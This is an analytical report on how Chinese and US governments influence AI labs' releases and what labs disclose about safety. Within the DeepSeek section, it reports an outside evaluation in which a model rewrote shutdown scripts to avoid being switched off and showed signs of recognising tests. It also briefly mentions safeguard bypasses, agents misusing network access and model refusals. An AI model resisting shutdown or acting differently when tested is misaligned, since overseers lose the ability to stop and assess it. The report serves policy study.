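These conditions would apply to quite different models. The research group Epoch AI estimates that no Chinese model released by 20 October had reached 10^26 operations, and that the largest had used about a fifth of that. Four Chinese models had passed 2 trillion parameters, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. The ranking condition is by far the loosest, because the draft names no ranking body and a top-ten place on a single measure could be enough. Officials would therefore have a lot of discretion over who needs a licence.

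The draft would ban the export of AI systems that are especially good at attacking computers, escaping from test environments or copying themselves. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson publicly cited possible attacks on critical infrastructure, defence industries and core government systems as reasons, as The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reported.

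The rules would have large exemptions. Foreign customers could still use a restricted model through an app or an API, and technology that is already public would not be covered. The ministry promised streamlined procedures, such as "automatic licences", for new open-source releases. Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, points out that China has no established procedure for automatic licences in technology exports, so it is unclear how automatic they would be. Automatic licences for imported goods usually take ten working days.

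Colville expects the ministry to use the licences mainly for monitoring, but he notes that it could later use them to delay or block a release. In 2025 the ministry similarly disrupted the world's supply of rare earths by delaying ordinary export licences.

One part of the announcement took effect immediately, and since 16 October companies have had to register exports of any of the 40 technologies in advance, including exports under deals already in progress. ChinaTalk found no precedent for this in earlier revisions of the catalogue. Companies must register when they sell or license technology abroad, or when control of it passes to a foreign owner. The form also includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-weight releases.

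Six days later, Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, posted that DeepSeek and MiniMax had finished registering and completed the procedures for open-sourcing and overseas use, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026). The quoted passages don't specify which models the companies registered or whether officials attached conditions. DeepSeek had no model above 2 trillion parameters, so if one of its models needed clearance, the ranking condition is the most likely reason. DeepSeek had also published DeepInfer, a system for running models more efficiently, on 20 October, and Colville thinks the draft might cover that system.

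Yuyuantantian's post is the only source for these clearances, and it was plainly meant to reassure. Yuyuantantian told AI companies to carry on as usual and contrasted China's approach with American export bans. The post is decent evidence that Beijing wanted the system to look quick and light, but much weaker evidence of what happens to a lab when officials dislike its release.

The month-long public comment period ended in mid-November. Ding and Anderson still described the rules as a draft in Bloomberg on 17 November, and no final version appears to have come out by early December. The temporary registration requirement is therefore probably the only part in force.

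### Weaker hacking skills and a closed Qwen

Chinese labs have changed what they release. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before launching it in early November, and Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba did not publish the weights for the latest version of its flagship Qwen model.

No order behind these changes has come to light. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argued in August that Beijing could certainly stop a company from releasing weights, through the law or otherwise. He inferred from the open release of DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 that officials had not considered those models an unacceptable risk. Officials may have changed their minds since. A secret order is hard to rule out, because a lab might not be free to mention an instruction from a security service, but there is no positive evidence of one.

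Labs' anticipation of the draft rules explains their models' weaker hacking skills fairly well. The draft would bar models with strong offensive abilities from leaving China but allow weaker ones out under an automatic licence. A lab that wants foreigners to download its models therefore has a good reason to remove those abilities before being asked to.

The timing is a slight problem for this explanation. Hy4 came out within about a month of the proposal, and Tencent would probably have had to start before the proposal to remove hacking material from the training data. But large labs may well have known what to expect, because according to Yuyuantantian's post, government departments had been developing the rules since the first half of the year and had consulted the industry.

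They may also have been worried about the models themselves. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said in November that models' cyber abilities would become strong enough to make real harm possible. In October, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organizations in 14 countries. In August, two months before the export proposal, Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3 after carrying out security reviews and warning organizations about vulnerabilities.

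The decision to keep Qwen closed looks more commercial. Earlier in the year, Alibaba had offered the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 only through its API, and Webster thought business reasons were the most likely explanation. Alibaba is a large cloud provider, so it can serve users itself and sell them other services. It resumed publishing weights with Qwen 3.8, but sought a share of the revenue from other companies that hosted the model. Only its latest change of policy came after the export proposal.

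Still, the draft would restrict weights but exempt API access, which gives Alibaba another reason to keep its models closed. If Alibaba got an automatic licence for the new Qwen and still withheld the weights, the commercial explanation would look much stronger.

### The June controls on Anthropic's models

The US order that took Fable 5 offline is much better documented. Anthropic launched the model on 9 June 2026, after the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organizations had helped test its safeguards. Anthropic received the order three days later, at 5:21 pm, in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The order applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't separate them from Americans at short notice, so it shut the model down worldwide.

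Anthropic said officials had given only verbal evidence of a way around the safeguards, which essentially involved asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws.

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs an export licence. The law firm Mayer Brown examined the letter's two legal grounds in an analysis on Mondaq (2026). One was a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation on exports that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

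Mayer Brown found both uses novel. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department had said that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had it. The department had never before used a rule about specific countries to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. The firm accepted, though, that the concern about foreign military intelligence had some factual basis, given the models' reported abilities.

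At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, said the letter had not gone through interagency review and hadn't needed to. The State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, therefore had no formal vote. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler declined to confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House beforehand. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

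Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, for the technical side. CAISI is one way a security service could have contributed. In May, NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses CAISI, described new agreements with AI developers that support testing in classified environments. Evaluators from across government can take part, and developers often supply versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. CAISI also gets regular feedback from an interagency task force whose founding members in 2024 included the NSA. But no public document shows that the NSA contributed to the Fable 5 letter.

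Lutnick lifted the restrictions in two stages. On 26 June he exempted, for Mythos 5 only, "certain trusted partners" and their foreign staff, as well as Anthropic's foreign employees. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, citing his department's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). Fable 5 became available again the next day.

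To get the restrictions lifted, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Lutnick added that he could reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. The promise about future models may be the most lasting result, because it gave the government a role in launches that hadn't happened yet. In return, the government lifted an order whose legal basis no court had tested.

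### The June executive order and OpenAI's staged launch

Ten days before the Fable 5 letter, President Trump had signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that told agencies to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". Under the framework, developers could give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before other trusted partners received it, and could choose those partners together with officials. The order states that its section on the framework does not authorize a mandatory licence for new models.

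It also lets a security service set the most important definition, that of a covered model. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. The decision is based on a classified process for measuring a model's hacking abilities.

Officials finished the framework by the August deadline and kept it private. The order doesn't classify the framework, but a White House official said that being unclassified didn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone", Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the White House meeting agreed to the arrangement, while much of the industry still didn't know which models it covered or who the trusted partners were.

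OpenAI had gone through an improvised version of this process before the framework existed. On 26 June it launched GPT-5.6 only as a limited preview. OpenAI said it had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities, and was starting "at their request" with a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to officials. About 20 organizations got access, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, a newsletter article from DeepLearning.AI, and OpenAI didn't name them.

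TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) summarises reporting by The Information that chief executive Sam Altman told staff the administration would approve customers case by case. The national security concerns reportedly came from the White House Offices of the National Cyber Director and of Science and Technology Policy. The administration believed a staggered release would let US intelligence agencies identify threats before hostile governments could use the model.

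CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI announced a full launch for 9 July. A source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had given the company permission to launch. A White House official disputed this, saying that no such permission was "required or granted" because the timing and scope of a release were entirely the company's decision.

Both accounts could be literally true. No known law or order required OpenAI to wait, but it had just seen a competitor lose its two best models overnight. Kessler made the connection himself at the July hearing. When asked whether the government could compel the next lab to come forward, he said companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the order's pathway. OpenAI complied but said, according to DW, that it didn't want this kind of process to become the long-term default. This looks a lot like informal government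 direction, even if everyone involved calls it voluntary.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over what a model would do for the government after purchase. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The company then insisted on its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The talks failed, and on 3 March 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes. Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

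On 27 August, a federal judge in California struck down Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk under a military procurement statute, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system. The judge also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

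On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled 2–1 against Anthropic, upholding its designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product. The majority saw no connection between the designation and Anthropic's public statements. It found that the Pentagon had skipped procedures the Act requires, but called this a harmless error, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026).

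The majority thought it sufficient that Anthropic had trained Claude and could in theory send updates, even though the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with the special government version after delivery. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the supporting evidence, which was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had objected that a possible operation would break its terms of use. The court found it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation.

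The court probably decided only that a buyer may reject a product that might refuse its orders, because Anthropic can still train Claude as it likes and sell it elsewhere. But a lab that depends on Pentagon contractors now has a strong financial reason to train a more obedient model. Lawyers at Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer worry that the decision could apply more broadly. If the ability to influence a product is enough to make its supplier a risk, they ask whether a cloud company that threatens to cut off a customer for not paying would also count as one.

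Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, since it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court appears not to have decided on the request by early December.

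### The NSA and the cryptography findings

In December 2026, newspapers reported what may be the clearest public case of a security service trying to steer a lab's research. While testing unreleased models, OpenAI and Anthropic had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The New York Times reported that the NSA asked both companies to pause this research. Heise's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* relays the Financial Times' version, in which the NSA wanted the companies to do such work only through tightly defined teams that coordinated closely with the agency.

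None of these reports identifies a legal basis for the request. The NSA did not immediately reply to questions from the news agency AFP, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI and Anthropic uncover encryption flaws*.

The companies answered on 5 December with a joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published. They wrote that they had reported the weaknesses to the government promptly and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They also defended the research, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing it down won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. They didn't mention the NSA's reported request.

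AFP took the statement as an apparent sign that the tests were continuing. That seems right, but it doesn't mean the labs turned the NSA down. The statement is also compatible with a small team continuing the research in coordination with the agency.

*OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery new and valid. This is some confirmation that the findings are real, but Whitehouse is not a distant observer. His centre belongs to GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency, and the NSA had briefed it. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the US government and the labs as coordinating to calm fears about encryption after a week of conflicting warnings.

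Consulting officials about a serious flaw is normal, and publishing an attack before anyone could defend against it would be reckless. Keeping the discovery dates secret is harder to justify on those grounds, though the dates might help a rival estimate how quickly the models are improving. Without the dates, outsiders can't check how promptly the labs reported the weaknesses or how long the NSA knew about them before the public did. This matters because the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, so it could benefit from a delay, although its public actions suggest it didn't want one. On 2 December it told the operators of national security systems to move immediately to newer encryption standards, which the labs say don't share the weaknesses.

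### Reasons, appeals and visible security services

The table compares these decisions on three things an outsider would want to know.

| Decision | Published reasons and criteria | Means of challenge | Visible role of a security service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese chatbot filing | Legal duty published, test contents secret | Unclear, since officials can delay without refusing | None |
| Chinese export proposal | Draft, thresholds and official reasons published | A month for comments, appeals against refusals unclear | None |
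| US letter on Fable 5 | Broad legal grounds, few technical details | Courts, on limited grounds | None confirmed |
| US framework for covered models | Order published, threshold classified, framework withheld | The order creates no enforceable rights | NSA director decides which models are covered |
| GPT-5.6 preview | General security concerns, no criteria | No formal decision to appeal | Intelligence agencies reportedly stood to benefit |
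| Pentagon designation | Reasons examined in court | Two court cases, with split results | None confirmed |
| NSA cryptography request | None published by the NSA | No known order to appeal | NSA reportedly made the request |

A Chinese lab can look up the proposed thresholds for an export licence and comment on them, while an American lab outside the government's circle can't look up the threshold for a covered model. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* criticises the American order for this and contrasts it with the European Union's AI Act, which gives regulators' power to demand information and evaluate models a published legal basis. The article also warns that without a common standard each lab has to bargain alone, and that a company the Pentagon has just labelled a risk has little leverage to refuse.

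The American system is better than China's at making officials explain their decisions afterwards. Kessler had to answer sceptical questions from both parties in public, and the Pentagon had to defend its evidence before judges. There is no sign that a CAC official who delayed a chatbot's release has faced anything similar.

Companies are clearly better able to appeal government decisions in the United States than in China, as Anthropic's victory in California shows. But a right of appeal helps less when the government acts quickly. Fable 5 was back online before any court had ruled on the customer lawsuit against the export controls. Congress also exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the ordinary law on judicial review of agencies, although a company can still argue that officials exceeded their powers. In China a company can sue over many administrative decisions,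 including the refusal of a permit, but a lab whose regulator keeps asking for another round of fine-tuning has no clear refusal to challenge.

The last column is the easiest to misread. On the public record, the NSA has a more direct part in American release decisions than the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, has in any Chinese release decision. This could reflect a real difference, or American officials may write the NSA's role into a public order while a Chinese service gives its views to a ministry and leaves no public trace.

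### How the known cases differ from the unseen ones

Is-informed letters are private. The public heard about the one to Anthropic because the company could obey it only by switching off a product already on the market. If Lutnick had sent it a month earlier, before the launch, Anthropic could have complied by keeping Fable 5 in-house, and no customer would have noticed. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained at the July hearing that officials increasingly make major policy through private letters to individual companies.

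The American record probably overstates conflict, because a company that objects has a reason to publish a statement or go to court, while one that agrees has little reason to say anything. GPT-5.6 is a partial exception, but that case became public largely because OpenAI had to explain to its customers why most of them couldn't have the model. Google also commented on the draft framework, but none of these reports describes the government delaying a Google launch. The government may not have asked for a delay, or Google may have agreed to one quietly.

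By contrast, the Chinese record is skewed towards approvals. The CAC publishes the filings it accepts, and a state-linked account announced that two well-known companies had quickly cleared the new export procedure. Neither source reported any refusals or the changes that officials demanded. The publicised cases alone are therefore not enough to conclude that Washington interferes with its labs more than Beijing does.

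Both records also mostly cover launches and sales, which customers can see. People affected by a decision about training data, or about hiding a behaviour in a model, could not have noticed it at the time. The main exception is the cryptography request, which concerned research on unreleased models. Even then, the government had its own reason to mention the findings, because it needed companies to change their encryption.

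These cases can't be used to estimate how often governments intervene. Three simple counts would help: how many is-informed letters the Commerce Department has sent to AI developers, how many models the NSA's director has designated as covered, and how many chatbots the CAC has sent back for more fine-tuning. Publishing these counts would reveal few secrets, but neither government appears to do so.

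## What the labs publish about safety and what they withhold

Labs publish more about safety than governments publish about their dealings with labs, but outsiders can check only part of what the labs publish. DeepSeek's most detailed safety policy is the 12-page "AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary". The company published it in the transparency centre of its website on 3 December 2026, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*. The policy appears to be DeepSeek's first safety framework, meaning a published policy on which risks a developer tests for and what results would delay or limit a release.

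### DeepSeek's release policy

The policy covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over a model. For each one DeepSeek plans to ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level, according to 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. The company then compares the model with its rivals and assigns it a level in each area:

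- **L1:** The model is weaker than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek can offer it online and publish its weights after ordinary checks.
- **L2:** The model matches or beats the strongest open-weight model but falls short of the leading closed ones. DeepSeek must apply strict safeguards and carry out a "red-line analysis" of how close the model comes to a danger the company has ruled out. An ethics committee must approve the release of the weights.
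- **L3:** The model matches or beats the leading closed models. DeepSeek keeps the weights private unless the red-line analysis finds an "internally documented" margin of safety.

Offering a model online and releasing its weights need separate approvals. DeepSeek can filter questions and answers on its own website, but the downloaded weights don't include those filters. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reported that DeepSeek therefore plans to test every open-weight candidate without them. This is probably the most useful part of the policy, since it tests a model as a hacker would run it.

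If the remaining risk is too high, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026).

The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts. The policy also separates the teams that test for safety from those that manage releases, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). That helps somewhat, but everyone involved still works for a company that one founder controls.

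More strangely, the levels depend on what other companies have released. If a competitor publishes the weights of a more dangerous model, DeepSeek's next model could fall from L2 to L1 without becoming any safer. A reasonable argument for this is that a second dangerous model adds less risk once anyone can download the first. But if several labs follow the same rule, the least careful of them sets the standard for the rest.

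The policy also has two gaps that matter for state influence. None of the four risk areas covers a backdoor or a secret loyalty, so a model could be at L1 in every area and still serve a hidden principal. The policy applies to two channels, open weights and online service, so it would seem not to cover a model that DeepSeek used only internally or gave privately to a state agency.

### An imaginary model at each level

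Suppose DeepSeek tests a new model on a set of hacking tasks. The model solves 60 percent of them, while the best open-weight rival solves 45 percent and the best closed one 58 percent. (These numbers are invented.) That puts it at L3 for cyberattacks. Suppose it is also at L2 for loss of control and L1 in the other two areas. DeepSeek could still offer the model online if it got the separate approval required for that, but the L3 result would prevent it from releasing the weights unless it found a margin of safety.

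| Step | DeepSeek's decision | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing rivals | Which models count as the strongest at hacking | The choice, if DeepSeek names the rivals, but not the reasons for leaving others out |
| Testing | The model solves 60 percent of the tasks | Nothing before release, though anyone can retest the weights once they are public |
| Assigning a level | L3 for cyberattacks | The level, if DeepSeek publishes the scores and not only a summary |
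| Red-line analysis | How close the model comes to enabling, say, an attack on a power grid | Very little, since this is a matter of expert judgement |
| Margin of safety | Whether the remaining gap is wide enough | Nothing, because the record is internal |
| Committee approval | Whether to publish the weights | The result, but not the discussion or any objections |

The choice of rivals can change a model's level. If DeepSeek had compared its model with a closed one that solved 65 percent of the tasks, its model would be at L2 and would no longer need a documented margin of safety. Honest testers could disagree about which comparison was right, since labs give models different tools and amounts of time. Closed models also refuse many hacking requests, which makes them look weaker than they are and would push DeepSeek's model towards a stricter level.

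The red lines are harder still to check. According to the Bulgarian news site Actualno, the policy bases them mainly on expert judgement and an emerging international discussion. It sets no fixed numerical limits and doesn't commit DeepSeek to publishing the full analysis of the safety margin for an L3 model. Some secrecy is sensible, because a detailed account of how close a model comes to being able to help make a pathogen could itself be dangerous. DeepSeek could still show the analysis to an outside reviewer in confidence, but none of the published accounts of the policy mentions a plan to do so.

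DeepSeek promises to publish a model card, a document describing the model, with every general-purpose release. The card should confirm that the company followed the policy, summarise the test results, including any from outside testers, and give the reasons for releasing the model. So when the committee approves a release, outsiders get an explanation and the weights they need to test it, which is a better check than most closed labs offer.

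When the committee refuses, outsiders may get neither, and may never learn that the model exists. They also couldn't tell whether the reason was a safety concern, a commercial decision, or an official's instruction to keep the weights in China. DeepSeek's approval is in addition to government filing and export clearance, and a published safety policy would give the company a respectable explanation for a refusal that came from the state. There is no sign that this has happened, and the policy is only days old.

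### The outside test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek commissioned an evaluation of the August version of V4 Pro from Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing. The late-November report, *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), found the model's dangerous abilities to be below those of both the strongest open-weight and the strongest closed models in every area tested. If DeepSeek's own tests gave the same results, the policy would put the model at L1 throughout, and its weights wouldn't need the committee's approval.

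Concordia designed and ran the tests. It agreed its fee in advance, and DeepSeek had no power to revise or veto the findings. That some findings were unflattering is modest evidence that these terms were kept. Without guardrails (extra filters around a model), V4 Pro rewrote shutdown scripts in 40 percent of the relevant cases to avoid being switched off. With guardrails, it did so in 12 percent. Its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when attackers adapted their prompts to get around its safety training.

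The shutdown figures might overstate or understate the model's resistance to shutdown in real use, because Concordia often saw signs that the model recognised it was being tested, including on a standard test of shutdown resistance.

Concordia's ties to DeepSeek also go beyond the terms. The two have a formal cooperation agreement, according to Báo Mới's *DeepSeek lo ngại nguy cơ mất kiểm soát mô hình AI*. Concordia and the Shanghai AI Laboratory also wrote the risk framework from which DeepSeek's new policy takes some of its red-line categories. These ties don't make the results wrong, and few organizations in China could have done the work. American labs have a similar problem. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) complained that the external reviewers AI companies rely on are not truly independent.

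The evaluation was also a black-box audit, run over an API. It covered cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control, but not hidden loyalties. Outsiders can therefore learn almost nothing from good results in those five areas about whether a state had influenced the model.

### What DeepSeek disclosed before

DeepSeek was testing for serious risks well before it published anything about them. In September 2025 the South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’* cited a person familiar with the matter who said the company had run such tests internally. Chang and Hsiao wrote in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny* that the scope and timing of the tests were unknown. They also reported that experts think Beijing's caution encourages companies to keep information about AI risks to themselves.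 That is plausible, but a company might also stay quiet because no rule requires it to publish and bad results could hurt sales.

The same month, *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model, which had been public since January. In response to peer reviewers, DeepSeek added details about the model's training data and safety. It rated R1's safety without filters as moderate, about the level of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and better with DeepSeek's filters on. The tests mostly measured whether the model gave harmful answers, and did not measure how much it could help a skilled attacker.

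Within a single month, DeepSeek published some safety results and kept others private, possibly because a journal can reject a paper, while nobody outside the company had comparable power over its internal tests.

DeepSeek discloses less about its training data. In explaining its training methods, the company says it wants to protect users' "right to know" and describes the data as public information from the internet and material licensed from other firms. The Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, which scores the company's disclosures item by item, quotes a similar description but gives DeepSeek zero for explaining how it acquires data. The score seems fair, because "licensed data" could come from almost anyone, and an auditor checking whether a state body had supplied slanted text would need the names of the suppliers and websites.

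### SemiAnalysis's count of 857 Chinese models

DeepSeek was not unusual among Chinese developers. In October 2026 the California research firm SemiAnalysis counted how often nine of them had published safety results. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reported that the firm reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 and found results it could match to a specific model for 31 of them, or 3.6 percent. Only nine of those 31 models had results available at or before launch.

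For each release, the researchers listed the date, the licence and whether the weights were public, then searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports. They counted a disclosure if it gave a number or a substantive finding on topics such as harmful answers, privacy, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) or dangerous abilities. According to the Arabic news site Arab48, they did not count general statements that a company had tested a model.

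SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 models. The other 13 had some disclosure, but no result matched to a specific model.

The 3.6 percent figure probably makes the most important models look less tested than they are, because the researchers didn't apply a flagship model's results to its smaller versions. A company that tested one model carefully and released it in ten sizes would score one out of ten. The rule is reasonable, because a smaller or retrained version can behave differently. The total also included 116 research models, which few people may ever have used. SemiAnalysis warned against using the figures to rank companies, because companies name and count versions differently.

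The study also gave no comparable figure for American developers. Leading US companies have published safety reports for some major launches, but they also release minor versions, and nobody seems to have counted those in the same way. The evidence therefore doesn't show how much Chinese labs publish relative to American ones.

The study also found that no major Chinese developer had released a leading text model with public tests covering cyberattacks, biology and loss of control, which is more telling than the percentage. Concordia's evaluation has since provided such tests for one DeepSeek model, but more than three months after the model's release.

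One explanation from SemiAnalysis for the labs' silence is that China's binding rules mainly concern applications and their effects on users, and don't require developers to assess or publish the risks of a model's abilities. If so, labs could publish very little without anyone ordering them to keep quiet.

### The Safety Index grades

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes the AI Safety Index, in which a panel of experts grades companies on their policies, tests and governance. The panel uses public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. In the December 2025 edition, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba received grades in the D range. Meta and xAI did too, so a poor grade is weak evidence of state control.

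The reviewers also praised China's requirements that companies label AI-generated content and report incidents. According to the index, these give Chinese firms stronger basic accountability than Western ones on some measures. State involvement increased accountability in these cases, although reports to a regulator don't necessarily reach the public.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* described Z.ai as more transparent than its Chinese peers and credited it with some meaningful arrangements for responding to incidents. It criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and otherwise suppressing dissent, which suggests that a company can discourage employees from speaking without a security service's involvement.

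This kind of index can't easily separate poor safety from poor disclosure. A lab that tests thoroughly in private looks much like one that hardly tests, unless it answers the survey. Even then, the graders have limited ways to check its answers. The grades are more useful for comparing what companies publicly commit to than for finding out what they do internally.

### Results that reach officials but not the public

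Sometimes the state has safety information that the public lacks. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under China's industry ministry, tests Chinese models with help from an industry alliance. In July 2025 it released evaluations of 15 models from three companies, including two from DeepSeek. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that CAICT's tests found high risks in Chinese models but most of the published results are anonymous.

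Companies may be willing to take part only if they stay anonymous. The results still show that the problems exist and that a state-backed institute was willing to publish them. But a customer can't use the results to avoid the worst model, and an outside auditor can't repeat the test on the same model and compare.

Z.ai used to publish a list of vulnerabilities that its GLM-5.3 model had found, which the company said contained only flaws that were already public. Colville reports in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that the list later disappeared from Z.ai's website, which now says future findings will appear through state vulnerability databases. An arm of the Ministry of State Security runs one of China's main vulnerability databases, so the ministry could see the model's findings before the public does if Z.ai submits them there. Nothing published so far shows that the ministry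 has used early access to a Z.ai finding.

Colville also notes that Chinese companies must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public. The United States has no comprehensive federal rule requiring public disclosure either, yet OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several incidents involving their own AI agents in 2026. The technical papers he reviewed from Chinese labs report some problems, such as agents exploiting network access they already had and crashing internal systems. None describes an agent breaking out of a properly secured test environment or causing an incident in someone else's systems. This may mean that no such incident has occurred, but the papers probably wouldn't mention one if it had.

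### State-linked labs that publish

State ties do not always stop a lab from publishing safety research. The Shanghai government backs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose researchers depend on public support much more directly than DeepSeek's do. In July 2025 the laboratory published a long study, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, that tested leading models for seven kinds of risk, including hacking, biological and chemical harm, deception, self-replication and collusion between AI systems.

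The laboratory set two thresholds for each risk, a yellow line for early warning and a red line for unacceptable danger. It found that no tested model had crossed a red line. Most had crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation, but none had reached it for hacking. For biology and chemistry, the researchers couldn't rule out that most models had crossed the yellow line. These results appeared while DeepSeek's own were still private.

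The laboratory was largely testing other organizations' models, so it had less to lose from bad results. A state-backed lab can also discuss rogue AI, which Chinese officials themselves describe as a danger, more easily than it can discuss what officials ask of labs. So the study is good evidence that state backing doesn't prevent a lab from publishing about safety, but it is weak evidence about whether such a lab would disclose political direction.

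The chairman of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, is also the country's national security adviser. G42 signed international safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and published its own safety framework in February 2025, almost two years before DeepSeek did. The framework covers biological threats and hacking, and sets the levels of model ability at which the company would tighten its security and limit how people could use a model.

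G42 had a strong reason to publish a detailed safety framework. It wanted advanced American chips, and American officials worried that the technology might reach China. The framework would help reassure them and G42's American partners. This suggests that a lab's disclosures depend partly on whom it needs to convince, though that motive doesn't make the framework insincere. Under SemiAnalysis's definition, the framework wouldn't count as a safety disclosure, because G42 promises tests in it but reports no results.

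Both cases are evidence against using a lab's openness or silence about safety to infer whether the state controls it. Two labs with close state ties published, while the privately controlled DeepSeek did not.

### How DeepSeek has answered regulators

A lab may leave a result unpublished out of commercial habit. Refusing to share it when asked is stronger evidence that the lab wants to keep something private. If the lab is legally barred from answering, that would suggest the state is responsible, but outsiders rarely know when such a bar exists.

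The clearest refusal to disclose information came from the companies behind DeepSeek. On 28 January 2025 the Italian data protection authority asked them what personal data they collected, where it came from, whether they used it for training and whether they stored it in China. It gave them 20 days to reply. The companies answered that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The authority called this completely unsatisfactory and on 30 January ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data. CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* lists Italy among the first places to block or ban the service.

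DeepSeek reportedly disputed jurisdiction and didn't say that Chinese secrecy law prevented it from replying. Its legal position was weak, because European data protection law also covers foreign companies that offer services to people in Europe. Many companies answer such questions about data collection and storage in their privacy policies.

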